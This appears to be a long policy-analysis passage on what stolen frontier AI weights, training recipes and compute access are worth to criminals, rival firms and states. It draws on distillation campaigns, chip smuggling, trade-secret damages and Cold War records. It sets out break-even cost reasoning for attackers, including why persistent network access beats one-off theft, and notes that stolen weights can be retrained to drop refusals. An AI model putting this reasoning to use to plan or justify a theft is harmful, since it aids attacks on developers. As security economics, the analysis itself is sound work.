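Training recipes lose value at different rates. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that some give an advantage for only weeks and others perhaps for years. A recipe stops being valuable when a better method replaces it or when other people work it out for themselves, whichever comes first. Others can work out a recipe much faster if its effects are visible from outside. Rivals could copy o1 quickly partly because any user could see that it reasoned at length before answering. A subtle improvement to training may leave no trace in the finished model's behaviour for competitors to copy.

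The depreciation formula doesn't suit recipes, because a recipe saves its holder money on every model trained while the recipe remains useful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a recipe cuts computing costs by 20% for a firm that would otherwise spend $500 million a year on training. It saves $100 million a year, so it is worth $25 million if it stays useful for three months and $300 million if it stays useful for three years. If the firm's spending without the recipe would have doubled every year, the three-year saving is $700 million.

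### One copy or lasting access

Slow operations to steal a single file are a poor investment. Suppose a year-long OC4 operation targets a model that cost $0.8 billion and was new when the operation began. If the cost of rebuilding the model falls by a factor of 3 per year, it will be $270 million by the end of the operation. Ignoring penalties, the attacker then needs about a 4% chance of success to break even on the full $10 million budget. If the cost falls by a factor of 16 per year, the model will be worth at most $50 million by the end, and the attacker needs at least a 20% chance.

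OC5 operations take years. After two years, rebuilding the same model would cost at most $89 million, so even certain success would not justify spending $100 million, a tenth of the $1 billion budget, to steal it. The stolen copy itself would be worth far less than $89 million, because open-weight models would probably have overtaken it well over a year earlier.

An attacker planning a long operation should therefore aim to take the newest model available when it gets in, and then keep its access. Suppose the rival firm copies each new model on release day for a year and stays ahead of open-weight models throughout. Its lead lasts for those 12 months and for another four after it loses access, until open-weight models catch up with its last copy. At $50 million a month, the access is worth $800 million, four times as much as one copy taken on release day. Lasting access may also expose recipes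 while researchers are still testing them, when they will stay valuable longest.

An attacker who stays in the developer's network to take more copies has to move terabytes of data each time, which gives the developer another chance to notice. Staying raises both V and q in the break-even rule. If a year of access raises the value of the theft from $200 million to $800 million, then at a 20% chance of success the expected gain rises from $40 million for a one-off theft to $160 million for staying. Staying is worthwhile unless the added risk of exposure increases expected losses by more than the extra $120 million. A state that uses the same foothold to spy on other targets would also lose access to them if the developer found it, so it might take one copy and then stay inactive.

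## What criminals, rival firms and states could gain, and cheaper ways to get it

The value of a month's lead depends on what the thief does with the model. The $50 million a month in the earlier examples is a reasonable figure for a rival firm that already has customers and chips. A criminal gang has neither, and a government may not be trying to make a profit. All three can also get part of what they want without breaking in, and no thief should pay more for a theft than the cheapest equivalent would cost.

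### What each attacker could do with the assets

| | Weights | Training recipe | Compute access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals | Sell the file, demand a ransom, or run the model without its safeguards | Sell it to a firm that can train models | Resell it, or use it for fraud and hacking |
| Rival firms | Serve customers, help their own researchers, or train other models on its answers | Train several generations of models more cheaply | Train or run models at somebody else's expense |
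| States | Spy, plan attacks and speed up research without a foreign company watching | Pass it to domestic developers | Get round limits on chip exports |

Criminals could run a stolen model as a paid service or sell the file to someone with more use for it. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short post he describes as hastily written, Banerjee doubts the service would make money. He argues that even a state such as Russia could not match OpenAI's prices, because it has too few chips and could not spread its costs over as many customers.

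The economics of inference support him. Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* notes that research costs the same however much revenue a model earns, while the cost of running it rises roughly in line with revenue. A thief who steals the weights avoids the research cost but still has to pay to run the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the developer spends 50 cents on inference for every dollar of sales. A thief with worse chips spends 75 cents to produce the same answers, and has to charge 30% less to attract customers who distrust an illegal service. The thief then loses five cents for every 70 cents of sales.

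Banerjee allows one exception, for an unreleased model that gives better value than anything on sale. He expects the developer to respond by releasing its own best model and undercutting the thief, though he wonders whether corporate bureaucracy would slow it down. Government restrictions can also keep a developer from competing. Freifeld (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* that the US Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest Mythos and Fable models in June, and that Anthropic then disabled them worldwide. A thief with a copy would have had no competition from the original while the shutdown lasted. But the thief would still have had trouble hiding where the model came from because, as Banerjee notes, a developer can train a model to react to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on any service it suspects.

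A thief who sells the file avoids the cost of chips. Banerjee thinks other states might pay more than $100 million for frontier weights, but this is a guess, not an observed price. He also gives reasons to doubt it. Open-weight models are close behind, the buyer could not profit from a public service either, and weights reveal little about how the developer made them. The seller also has little time. If open-weight models catch up in four months, spending two months finding a buyer and proving that the file is genuine uses up half the lead. The buyer also can't be sure that the seller won't sell the same file again.

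A gang might instead want the model for its own crimes. Anyone who holds the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. But criminals can do the same to an open-weight model for free, so stealing a model gains them only its lead in ability over open-weight ones. AISI put that lead at four to seven months of progress for hacking.

Most criminals could do little with a training recipe except sell it. Selling it is hard because buyers will want to see the recipe before paying, and once they have read a method that fits into a few sentences, they no longer need to pay. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some techniques applied after training are so cheap that a small team, or even one person, could use them to improve a free model. A criminal could use a stolen recipe of that kind without a large cluster of chips.

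### Rival firms and states

A rival firm that sold a stolen model's answers under its own name would risk a lawsuit once somebody recognised the model. Using the model internally would be safer. The firm's engineers could work with it, and the firm could train its own models on as many answers as its chips could produce. It could also use a stricter form of distillation, training a new model to match the probabilities that the stolen one gives to every possible next word. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that distillation now usually means training on answers bought through a paid service, which contain much less information than those probabilities.

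A recipe is worth more to a firm that spends more on training. Suppose a stolen method cuts spending on computing for research and training by 20%. On the budgets described earlier, it would save MiniMax $28 million a year, Z.ai $43 million and OpenAI $1 billion. The firms with the most reason to steal recipes would therefore save the least money by using them. According to Epoch AI, some methods also save proportionally more in larger training runs, including the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. A method may also be worth little to a thief whose chips differ from those it was written for.

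Recipes could still matter a great deal to a country that is short of chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that training compute grows about fivefold a year. Combined with the threefold annual gain from better methods, that increases the effective compute behind frontier models about fifteenfold a year. A state that stole a full year of recipes would get the threefold gain but would still need chips for the fivefold one. If its developers had a fifth of the compute they needed, the recipes would give them the equivalent of three-fifths.

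A state that has a model's weights can use them for spying, surveillance and hacking without relying on a foreign company that might read its questions or cut off the service. Free models already make this possible. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by the Washington research group CNAS, the Chinese army unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a Chinese firm on a system that runs on DeepSeek. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) cites dozens of Chinese military contracts for systems that use DeepSeek's models. A stolen American model would be worth only its improvement over those systems, which may be small for routine work such as translating or summarising documents.

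Banerjee sees the most value in an unreleased model that speeds up AI research. In his example, a developer is privately using a model that makes its research five times faster, and a lagging country steals a copy and gains the same advantage. In April 2026 Epoch AI described the gains from AI in AI research as perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years. A state that shares this expectation might pay now for a foothold in a developer's network, even if it would not pay much for the current model.

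### The chips needed to run a stolen model

A thief who wants to serve as many people as the developer does needs about as many chips. Ord uses this to argue that securing weights could become less important if training runs stopped growing and developers improved their models mainly by giving them more computing for each answer. Stolen weights would then save the thief only the cost of a training run, which would fall every year, and the thief would still have to pay for the extra computing. At the scale of the leading services, Ord expects these running costs to make up most of the total.

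Training runs have kept growing. Grok 4, released a few months after Ord's paper, took about 24 times as much computing to train as GPT-4, so stealing its weights would save a thief much more. But Ord's point about running costs applies even if training runs keep growing. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on running models for users and about $0.5 billion on the final training runs of the models it released. A thief who stole all of those models and tried to replace OpenAI would have avoided the $0.5 billion but still paid the $1.8 billion, or 78% of the total.

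A thief who runs the stolen model on a small scale would pay much less. One-thousandth of OpenAI's use would have cost about $1.8 million that year, which an intelligence agency could easily afford. The cost of chips therefore limits commercial use of stolen weights much more than it limits using them to spy on selected people or plan a break-in.

It could also limit the use of stolen models as researchers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has estimated that the chips used to train a frontier model can run millions of copies of it. Suppose a developer can run one million copies and a thief, with 1% as many chips, can run 10,000. If each copy needs a hundred times as much computing to do its best work, the developer can run 10,000 and the thief only 100. Ord expects extra computing to help most on long tasks with answers that are easy to check, including some kinds of mathematics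 and programming. Much AI research involves programming of that kind.

### The cheapest substitute

The most an attacker should pay for a stolen asset depends on the best alternative it has:

most a thief should pay = value of the stolen asset − value of the substitute + cost of the substitute

If a substitute is as good as the stolen asset, an attacker has no reason to spend more on the theft than the substitute costs, which is nothing for an equivalent open-weight model.

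In the earlier example, a copy stolen on release day gave the rival firm a four-month lead worth $200 million. Suppose the firm could instead spend $10 million on distillation and have a weaker model one month after the release, which would earn it $30 million a month for the other three months. Distillation would then gain the firm $80 million after its cost, so the firm should pay at most $120 million for the stolen weights. This $120 million is also the V in the break-even rule, before multiplying by the chance of success.

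The main substitutes for stealing recipes are published research and hiring people who already know the methods, which costs a salary and is usually legal if they bring no documents with them. Neither fully replaces theft. Epoch AI notes that researchers move in both directions between firms with many chips and firms with few, and it doubts that the knowledge they carry could make up for a tenfold difference in computing. The main substitutes for stealing weights are open-weight models and distillation. A state or firm that can get enough chips, legally or by smuggling, can also train its own model.

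### The distillation campaigns

Distillation is the substitute with the most public evidence, because companies that sell access to models can count the requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of making more than 16 million exchanges (a request and the model's answer) with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax. The exchanges mostly targeted coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours.

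In June Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter to two senators, saying that operators affiliated with Alibaba had made more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Freifeld's request for comment. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer might make.

Anthropic attributed the February campaigns by matching network addresses, payment details and other data about the requests, and in some cases other companies confirmed what it had seen. But the request counts are Anthropic's own, and it has a commercial interest in stopping distillation. The counts could also include some unrelated requests, because the resellers that carried the traffic mixed in requests from other customers.

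On 8 September the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) repeated the accusation in a joint advisory and added StepFun and Z.ai to the four companies already named. The agencies said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. CyberScoop quotes their judgement that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. The agencies also wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that they inferred this awareness and presented no direct evidence of government direction.

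China rejects the accusation. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning urged the United States to "refrain from making unfounded accusations or smears" (AP, *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*). The commerce ministry called the charge baseless. It described distillation as a neutral method used throughout the industry and accused Washington of a double standard, because American developers had disclosed distilling Chinese models (summarised in National Law Review, *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*, 2026). None of the six companies answered requests for comment (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026).

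### What a campaign costs

The price of a campaign follows from three numbers:

cost = exchanges × tokens per exchange × price per token

CNAS reports an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, or roughly 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange. Early in 2026, Anthropic's list prices for its mid-range Sonnet models were $3 per million tokens sent to the model and $15 per million tokens it produced. The prices for its larger Opus models were $5 and $25. The lowest cost in the table assumes 10,000 tokens per exchange, all at $3 per million. The middle range assumes $15 per million for every token, and the highest cost assumes 25,000 tokens per exchange at $25 per million.

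| Campaign | Exchanges | Tokens | Lowest cost | Cost at $15 per million | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 billion | $4,500 | $23,000–$56,000 | $94,000 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | $0.1 million | $0.5–1.3 million | $2.1 million |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130–325 billion | $0.4 million | $2.0–4.9 million | $8.1 million |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 288–720 billion | $0.9 million | $4.3–10.8 million | $18 million |

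Epoch AI's guess of 100 billion tokens for MiniMax is slightly below the range in the table. The number of accounts provides a separate check on the Alibaba figure. If all 25,000 accounts had been individual Anthropic subscriptions, which cost $20 to $200 a month, two months' fees would have totaled $1 million to $10 million. Nobody has disclosed the account types, but the two methods give similar estimates.

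The developers may have paid less than list price. The three agencies wrote that Chinese developers saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams, and that resellers offer access for a fraction of the official price. Staff, replacements for banned accounts and any undetected campaigns raise the total. Training on the answers adds little. One pass over 720 billion tokens with a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 takes about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, and costs roughly $250,000 at 35% utilisation and $2 a chip-hour. A large campaign therefore costs between $1 million and $20 million, compared with $800 million to repeat Grok 4's final run.

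The three agencies call DeepSeek's claim to have trained V3 for $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data that DeepSeek obtained by distillation. At the table's prices, the Claude exchanges that Anthropic counted would have added less than 2% to that figure. Most of the models that the agencies list as DeepSeek's targets came out after V3, so DeepSeek could not have used them to train it. It may have taken far more from OpenAI's earlier models. The agencies may also have meant what the American companies spent on developing the abilities that DeepSeek copied, which would be a much larger sum but was never a cost to DeepSeek.

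### How much distillation helps

Researchers disagree about how far Chinese developers depend on distillation. CNAS argues that it would be "a remarkable strategic error" for competitive firms to invest so much in campaigns that did not pay off. This is weaker evidence of dependence than it seems, because a firm should be willing to spend $5 million on distillation even for a modest improvement in its models. CNAS also cites the small size of China's industry for supplying expert-written training data, and a Fudan University researcher who urged Chinese companies to give up their "reliance on shortcuts".

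*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) takes the opposite view, doubting that Chinese progress would slow much without the outputs of frontier models. It accepts that these outputs are a very efficient way to start teaching a model to reason, but calls their effect oversold. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* expects that an end to distillation would temporarily set back some developers, mostly independent ones. It expects less effect on large technology companies, which have their own data.

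Outsiders can't test how much distillation helps Chinese models. CNAS explains that a test would mean training the same Chinese model with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and outsiders have neither the model nor the data. The pattern of results is also inconclusive. Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and programming, perhaps because those skills are easy to distil or because Chinese developers chose to concentrate on them.

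In smaller cases that Epoch AI examined, Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models improved after training on answers from DeepSeek-R1. On a test of graduate-level science they matched models trained with several times more computing, and on a mathematics test they matched models trained with at least a hundred times more. Gains on a broad range of tests were smaller. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute, beat its best open competitors of similar size after training on about a sixth as many tokens, though improvements other than distillation probably contributed. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the computing needed for training severalfold, but probably not tenfold. If it cut the cost of Kimi K2.5's final training run by a factor of three, from about $27 million to $9 million, Moonshot would have saved about $18 million. That is about nine times the highest estimate of what its detected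 requests cost.

Distillation copies only part of a model's ability, however, and smaller copies lose more. DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Distilled models also tend to do best on the tests their makers targeted, and they often recall fewer facts than the original.

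Distillation also cannot replace all of the developer's training. Lambert's *How distillation is used today* says it is mainly used in the stage where a model learns to imitate good examples, with datasets of about a million prompts. Lambert thinks that data is very hard to train on without the original model's reasoning, which many American developers hide. Epoch AI expects a developer that distils to need its own large-scale reinforcement learning as well. That requires chips and a large collection of practice tasks, which stolen weights would not provide. The weights would, however, let a thief see all of the model's reasoning and run the model without sending requests that the developer could detect.

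Distillation also requires access to the model. If a developer keeps its best model for itself or for selected customers, stealing the weights may be the only way to get that model's abilities early. Distillation therefore reduces the value of weights much more for models on public sale than for unreleased ones.

Distillation is also safer for the attacker than a break-in. An article in Just Security argues that firms have faced a "high expected benefit and near-zero expected cost", though both it and CNAS propose sanctions. In the break-even rule, q × L has so far been close to zero for distillers.

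### Smuggled chips and stolen accounts

A state or firm with enough chips can train its own model instead of stealing weights. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, which they and others had exported, or tried to export, to China or elsewhere in breach of export controls.

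At about $30,000 each, $160 million would buy roughly 5,300 chips. If each ran as fast as an H100 at 35% utilisation, they could repeat Kimi K2.5's final training run in about five weeks, but would need more than eight years to repeat Grok 4's. One smuggling operation of that size could give a skilled developer enough chips to train a good model, or a government enough to run a stolen one for its own staff. The $160 million is the value of the chips, so it can't be used to work out how much extra Chinese buyers paid for smuggled ones.

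The case shows one of several ways around the controls. According to Just Security, a senior American official said in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips, Nvidia's fastest. Chinese developers have also rented American chips through cloud companies in other countries, and have physically carried training data to computing centres in Southeast Asia. In January the US government began deciding case by case whether to license H200 sales to Chinese companies, after previously presuming it would refuse. If more chips arrive legally, the premium for smuggled chips should fall, as should the extra value that a government places on weights because it lacks the chips to train them.

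Compute access has an observable market. CNAS describes resellers in China, known as transfer stations, that sell access to American models. They sell on the shopping sites Taobao and Xianyu, where the largest seller of Claude access has completed more than 50,000 transactions. One operator, CloseAI, lists banned accounts among its ordinary business expenses. Some of the access comes from shared subscriptions or fraudulent accounts, and some from theft. In December 2024 Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen logins for OpenAI models on its Azure cloud. People used the service to make sexual deepfakes.

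Resellers in China charge a fraction of the official price for Claude, according to the three agencies, even though Anthropic does not sell it there. This suggests that access costs the resellers little and that they have plenty of it. A thief would probably get much less for stolen access than the owner loses. For example, if a thief runs up $10,000 of charges on a stolen login before the owner notices, and buyers pay 30% of the official price, the thief makes $3,000.

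Those prices also limit what criminals could earn from stolen weights. A gang offering a stolen copy of Claude to Chinese customers would compete with resellers of the real Claude and, unlike them, would have to pay for the chips to run it.

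## What courts and settlements have said technology secrets are worth

Frontier models have no market price, but judges and juries have put a value on other stolen technology secrets, including those about radios, aircraft windows and insurance software. Their awards are a useful check on the estimates so far, although a total such as $764.6 million is mostly punitive damages and may count the same benefit twice.

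### Three measures and a multiplier

The Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA), a US federal law of 2016, lets the owner of a stolen secret sue for compensation. Courts can measure it in three ways:

- Actual loss is what the theft cost the owner, usually in lost profits.
- Unjust enrichment is what the thief gained. The owner can recover this as well as its own loss, as long as the court doesn't count the same money twice.
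- A reasonable royalty is a fee for the use of the secret, and it replaces the other two measures.

If the theft was "willful and malicious", the court can punish the thief by adding exemplary damages of up to twice the compensation, so the total award can reach three times the compensation.

Actual loss measures the harm to the developer, while unjust enrichment is closest to V, the value to the attacker. Exemplary damages belong in L, the loss that follows from being caught. If a court made a thief hand over everything it gained and pay twice that amount on top, theft would still be profitable on average, leaving aside the cost of the operation, as long as fewer than one in three successful thefts led to that penalty.

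### Avoided costs

A thief's enrichment can be the profit it made with the secret or the research and development it didn't have to pay for, which lawyers call avoided costs. Avoided costs are the same as the replacement cost of the stolen asset, so they raise the same question of whose cost to count.

In Epic Systems' case against Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian technology company, the courts based damages on what the research would have cost Tata. Tata had taken thousands of files about Epic's medical-records software and used them to compare Epic's product with its own. *The Debate Over Avoided Cost Damages in Trade Secret Misappropriation Cases* (Smolowe, Cummings and colleagues, 2026) explains that Epic offered evidence of what the research would cost, and that Tata's own expert said the figure should be 30% to 40% lower because Tata's staff were cheaper. The award was $140 million,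 which implies a figure of $200 million to $233 million before that reduction.

Replacement cost can differ greatly from what the thief gained, as the dispute between Syntel and TriZetto shows. TriZetto makes software for health insurers, and Syntel, a former subcontractor, used TriZetto's secrets to upgrade the software for one insurer. The case produced at least six sums for the same secrets. All but the $70 million are in *Syntel Sterling Best Shores Mauritius Ltd. v. TriZetto Grp., Inc* (2023), a ruling by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. The $70 million comes from *Recovering Avoided Costs as Damages (Part 2)?*, a note on the retrial by the law firm Farella.

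| Sum | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Over $500 million | Everything TriZetto spent on developing the software |
| $285 million | The part of that spending that TriZetto's expert said Syntel had avoided |
| $142 million | A royalty, set at half of the avoided costs |
| $70 million | TriZetto's lost profits, as decided at the retrial |
| $8.5 million | TriZetto's lost profits on the one upgrade, as estimated at the first trial |
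| $0.8 million | Syntel's profit on that upgrade |

The jury awarded $285 million for avoided costs and $570 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge halved. The Second Circuit threw out the $285 million because TriZetto still had its secrets, they were worth more than before, and a court order barred Syntel from using them again. In the court's view, an owner can recover avoided costs only if the theft harmed it beyond its lost profits, for example by destroying the secret's value.

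The court was deciding what TriZetto was owed, but the $285 million was also a poor estimate of what the secrets were worth to Syntel. Syntel sold services and never built a competing product, so it had not saved the cost of developing one. It also had a cheap alternative to taking the secrets, because TriZetto routinely let other service firms use the same material, often for free.

Syntel's $0.8 million profit understates what the secrets were worth to it, however, because the court order cut its plans short. TriZetto's lawyer pointed to evidence that Syntel hoped to make $1 billion with them. A court usually sees only what an attacker gained before it was stopped, but the attacker sets its budget by what it expects to gain.

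### A split between the courts

Other appeals courts have been more generous to owners. IPWatchdog (2023) argued that the Second Circuit had misread the law, which lets an owner recover its loss "and" any gain to the thief not already counted in that loss. The Fifth Circuit (2025), which covers Texas, largely agreed in another suit against Tata, brought by Computer Sciences Corporation (CSC). It held that an owner doesn't have to prove a separate harm to recover what a thief saved by stealing its secret.

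Tata used CSC's insurance software to help build a rival product and win a $2.6 billion contract with the insurer Transamerica. CSC's expert estimated Tata's gain at $56.2 million when measured by the research costs it avoided, and $55.5 million when measured by the profits it expected. The two methods rarely agree this closely, and the same expert produced both figures, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

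The Fifth Circuit kept the $56.2 million award but ordered the trial court to narrow its injunction. If Tata had paid to develop the software honestly, it would now own it, so making Tata pay those costs and also banning the product would charge it twice. The ban on using CSC's own secrets stayed. On 15 June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Tata's appeal. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Allows Circuit Split to Persist, Leaving Intact Avoided-Cost Damages Theory* (2026) notes that the appeals courts still disagree.

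The disagreement would matter a great deal for stolen weights. Suppose a rival firm steals a model that would cost $800 million to rebuild, and nobody else gets the weights. Before a court stops it, the rival earns $10 million, all from customers who would otherwise have paid the developer, and the developer loses $30 million in profit. Under the Second Circuit's approach, the developer could probably recover $30 million, or $90 million with the maximum exemplary damages. Under the Fifth Circuit's, it could claim the $800 million, or $2.4 billion with exemplary damages, though the judges would try to avoid making the thief both pay for the model and give it up.

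If the thief published the weights, even the Second Circuit might allow the larger claim, because publication would destroy the secret. Four appeals courts have taken positions on avoided costs, but none covers California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are headquartered.

### Five awards compared

| Case | The secret | First award | After appeal or retrial | Compensation in the final sum | Measure |
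|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic v. Tata | Files on medical-records software | $940 million | $280 million | $140 million | Avoided costs |
| PPG v. Jiangsu Tie Mao | Plastic for aircraft windows | $26.4 million | $26.4 million | $8.8 million | Avoided costs |
| TriZetto v. Syntel | Health-insurance software and tools | $855 million | $70 million | $70 million | Avoided costs, then lost profits |
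| Motorola v. Hytera | Code and designs for two-way radios | $765 million | $407 million, with part still undecided | $136 million | Thief's profits |
| CSC v. Tata | Insurance software | $210 million | $168 million | $56 million | Avoided costs |

Three of the initial awards were above $700 million, but the compensation that remained was between $9 million and $140 million, mostly because the initial awards included punitive damages. In the Epic case, the jury set these at $700 million, and the courts later cut them to $140 million, according to IPWatchdog's *Trade Secret Misappropriation* (2025).

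In the smallest case, Jiangsu Tie Mao, a Chinese glass company, got a confidential report from a former PPG employee and asked PPG's own subcontractor to make the same window moulds. The subcontractor warned PPG. According to Smolowe and colleagues, the appeals court accepted that Tie Mao had gained nothing commercially but still made it pay three times the development costs it had avoided.

TriZetto's lost profits on the upgrade were about ten times Syntel's profit. In the radio case, Hytera made $135.8 million in profit from Motorola's stolen secrets, more than the $86.2 million in profit that Motorola lost over the same three years.

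These awards also make the earlier figure of $50 million a month for a rival firm's gain from a frontier model look high. Hytera's profits on the stolen technology averaged about $3.6 million a month in their best documented period. At $50 million a month, a four-month lead would be worth $200 million, more than the final compensation in any of the five cases. The largest AI companies sell far more than a radio maker does, so the figure could still be right for a rival with revenue on that scale, but it should not be applied to smaller ones.

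### From Motorola's verdict to Hytera's gain

Motorola's case against Hytera, a Chinese radio maker, is the best of the five for estimating the value of a theft. Hytera sold products containing the stolen code for years, and it admitted the theft on appeal. Most of the figures come from the Seventh Circuit's judgment, *Motorola Solutions, Inc. v. Hytera Communications Corporation Ltd* (Hamilton, 2024).

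Hytera had struggled to build digital radios as good as Motorola's. In 2007 and 2008 it recruited three Motorola engineers in Malaysia, who brought source code and thousands of technical documents with them. From 2010 it sold radios that worked just like Motorola's. In 2020 a jury awarded Motorola $764.6 million.

| Step | Amount removed | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Jury's award | | $764.6 million |
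| Take out exemplary damages | $418.8 million | $345.8 million |
| Take out avoided research costs, which the jury had added to profits | $73.6 million | $272.2 million |
| Discount to mid-2008 at 10% a year | About $127 million | About $145 million |

The trial judge removed the $73.6 million because Hytera's profits already included what it saved by not paying for the research. The remaining $272 million is Hytera's worldwide profit on the radios from 2010 to June 2019. Half of it falls under copyright law, and the Seventh Circuit limited that half to sales in the United States. By January 2025, Motorola was asking for as little as $14.6 million for that half, according to Law360's *Motorola Solutions, Inc. et al v. Hytera Communications Corporation Ltd. et al*. Hytera still made the foreign profits, so they belong in an estimate of what the theft was worth to the company.

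The discounting matters because Hytera waited years for the money. It made about $21 million a year in profit until May 2016 and $43 million a year after that. If the profits were spread evenly within each period, they were worth about $145 million in mid-2008, when the engineers were copying files. At a discount rate of 15% a year, they were worth about $110 million.

Even $145 million may be too high, because it attributes all the profit to the theft. Hytera argued that its own work had contributed, but the courts rejected that argument for the trade-secret award. If half the profit came from Hytera's own work, the theft was worth about $72 million.

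V could exceed the $73.6 million in research costs that Hytera avoided, because Hytera probably could not have done the research itself. It had no working prototype after years of effort, according to the Northern District of Illinois in *Motorola Solutions, Inc. v. Hytera Communications Corporation Ltd* (2025). Profit is therefore the better measure, and a reasonable range for V is $70 million to $145 million.

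Hytera gave the first engineer it recruited shares that were later worth about $2.5 million. If those shares had been its only cost, and ignoring penalties, a 4% chance of success would have made the theft worth trying.

Hytera's penalties were large but came late. In March 2026 a judge fined it $50 million in a separate criminal case (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Chinese Telecommunications Company Fined $50 Million for Conspiring To Steal Technology*, 2026). By July 2026 it had paid $232 million of the civil judgment (Critical Communications Review, *Motorola Solutions Recovers $232 Million From Hytera as Landmark Trade Secret Case*, 2026). If in mid-2026 Hytera had paid both the fine and the full $407.4 million that survived the appeal, the total would be worth about $82 million when discounted to 2008 at 10% a year. Hytera would then have made a net gain if all the profit was due to the theft,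 and a small net loss if only half was. This estimate leaves out interest, legal fees and the royalty of 100% of profits that the trial court imposed on sales after June 2019.

### Settlements and the first AI suits

A settlement is the price both sides accepted for ending a lawsuit, which can differ from what the technology is worth. Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, accused Uber of using its designs for laser sensors and claimed nearly $1.9 billion. In 2018, a few days into the trial, Waymo accepted 0.34% of Uber's shares, then worth about $245 million. Uber paid to end the trial as well as for any use of the designs.

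The settlement between two Korean battery makers, LG Energy Solution and SK Innovation, was larger. In 2021 a US trade agency found that SK had destroyed evidence and barred it for ten years from importing many of its batteries and components. SK, which was building factories in Georgia that depended on those imports, agreed two months later to pay LG 2 trillion won, or about $1.8 billion. That sum reflects what SK stood to lose in the American market, so SK might have paid it even if it could have developed the same technology cheaply.

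AI companies have begun to sue over training methods and code. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, accusing him of copying confidential files about its Grok models. A month later it sued OpenAI, claiming that OpenAI had hired away employees to get xAI's secrets. In February 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed the complaint against OpenAI but allowed xAI to amend it. She was deciding whether the case could proceed, so she did not rule on what the secrets were worth.

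A developer that wants such a price has to describe its recipe to the court in detail. TriZetto's witnesses explained each of its secrets to the jury, including how the company had developed it and what it was worth. Courts can keep that evidence from the public, but a developer may still prefer to settle or not sue rather than discuss its best methods in front of a rival's lawyers and experts.

### Thefts that never reach a civil court

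Only thefts that somebody notices lead to lawsuits. PPG learned of the theft because the thief approached its subcontractor, and Hytera sold its copies openly at trade shows. A firm that used stolen weights only for its own research would leave fewer signs of the theft. Court cases therefore overrepresent thieves that put the secret into a product, and those thieves may have earned the most from it.

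The largest awards attract attention before the appeals are over. In 2022 a Virginia jury awarded the software company Appian about $2 billion against its competitor Pegasystems. An appeals court threw out the award in 2024, partly because the trial judge had wrongly made Pegasystems prove which of its sales had nothing to do with the secrets. Estimates of V based on awards should account for appeals and exclude any punitive damages. A reduced award can also be too low, as when Motorola lost its claim to Hytera's foreign profits.

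Defendants also do not always pay what courts award. Two of Hytera's American subsidiaries went bankrupt in 2020. In 2025, Motorola Solutions' *Hytera Continues to Use Stolen Trade Secrets* put the unpaid part of the judgment at over $370 million and said that a court had held Hytera in contempt three times since 2023 for disobeying its orders. An attacker with few assets within reach of American courts should expect a smaller L than the amounts awarded.

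Thefts on behalf of states rarely lead to a civil award. A company is unlikely to collect damages from a foreign intelligence service, and the company's own government may not want to reveal how it discovered the theft. Prosecutors can charge the individuals involved, as they did the former Google engineer Linwei Ding, but a court can convict them without working out what a secret was worth to the government that received it.

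## What technology theft saved the Soviet bloc

Estimating the value of theft by a state requires records other than court awards, and the best come from the Cold War. Soviet ministries counted the roubles they saved by using Western technology, and East Germany's foreign intelligence service kept a database of the scientific reports its informants sent. Western governments obtained the Soviet figures during the Cold War, and researchers got the East German database after it ended.

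### How Moscow ordered technology

The Military-Industrial Commission (VPK, from its Russian initials) oversaw the development of every Soviet weapon. Its members included the heads of the ministries that made aircraft, missiles and electronics. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), weapons designers asked for Western documents or equipment through their ministries. The VPK compiled these requests into lists and assigned each item to one or more collectors, such as the KGB, military intelligence (the GRU), the East European services or the Ministry of Foreign Trade.

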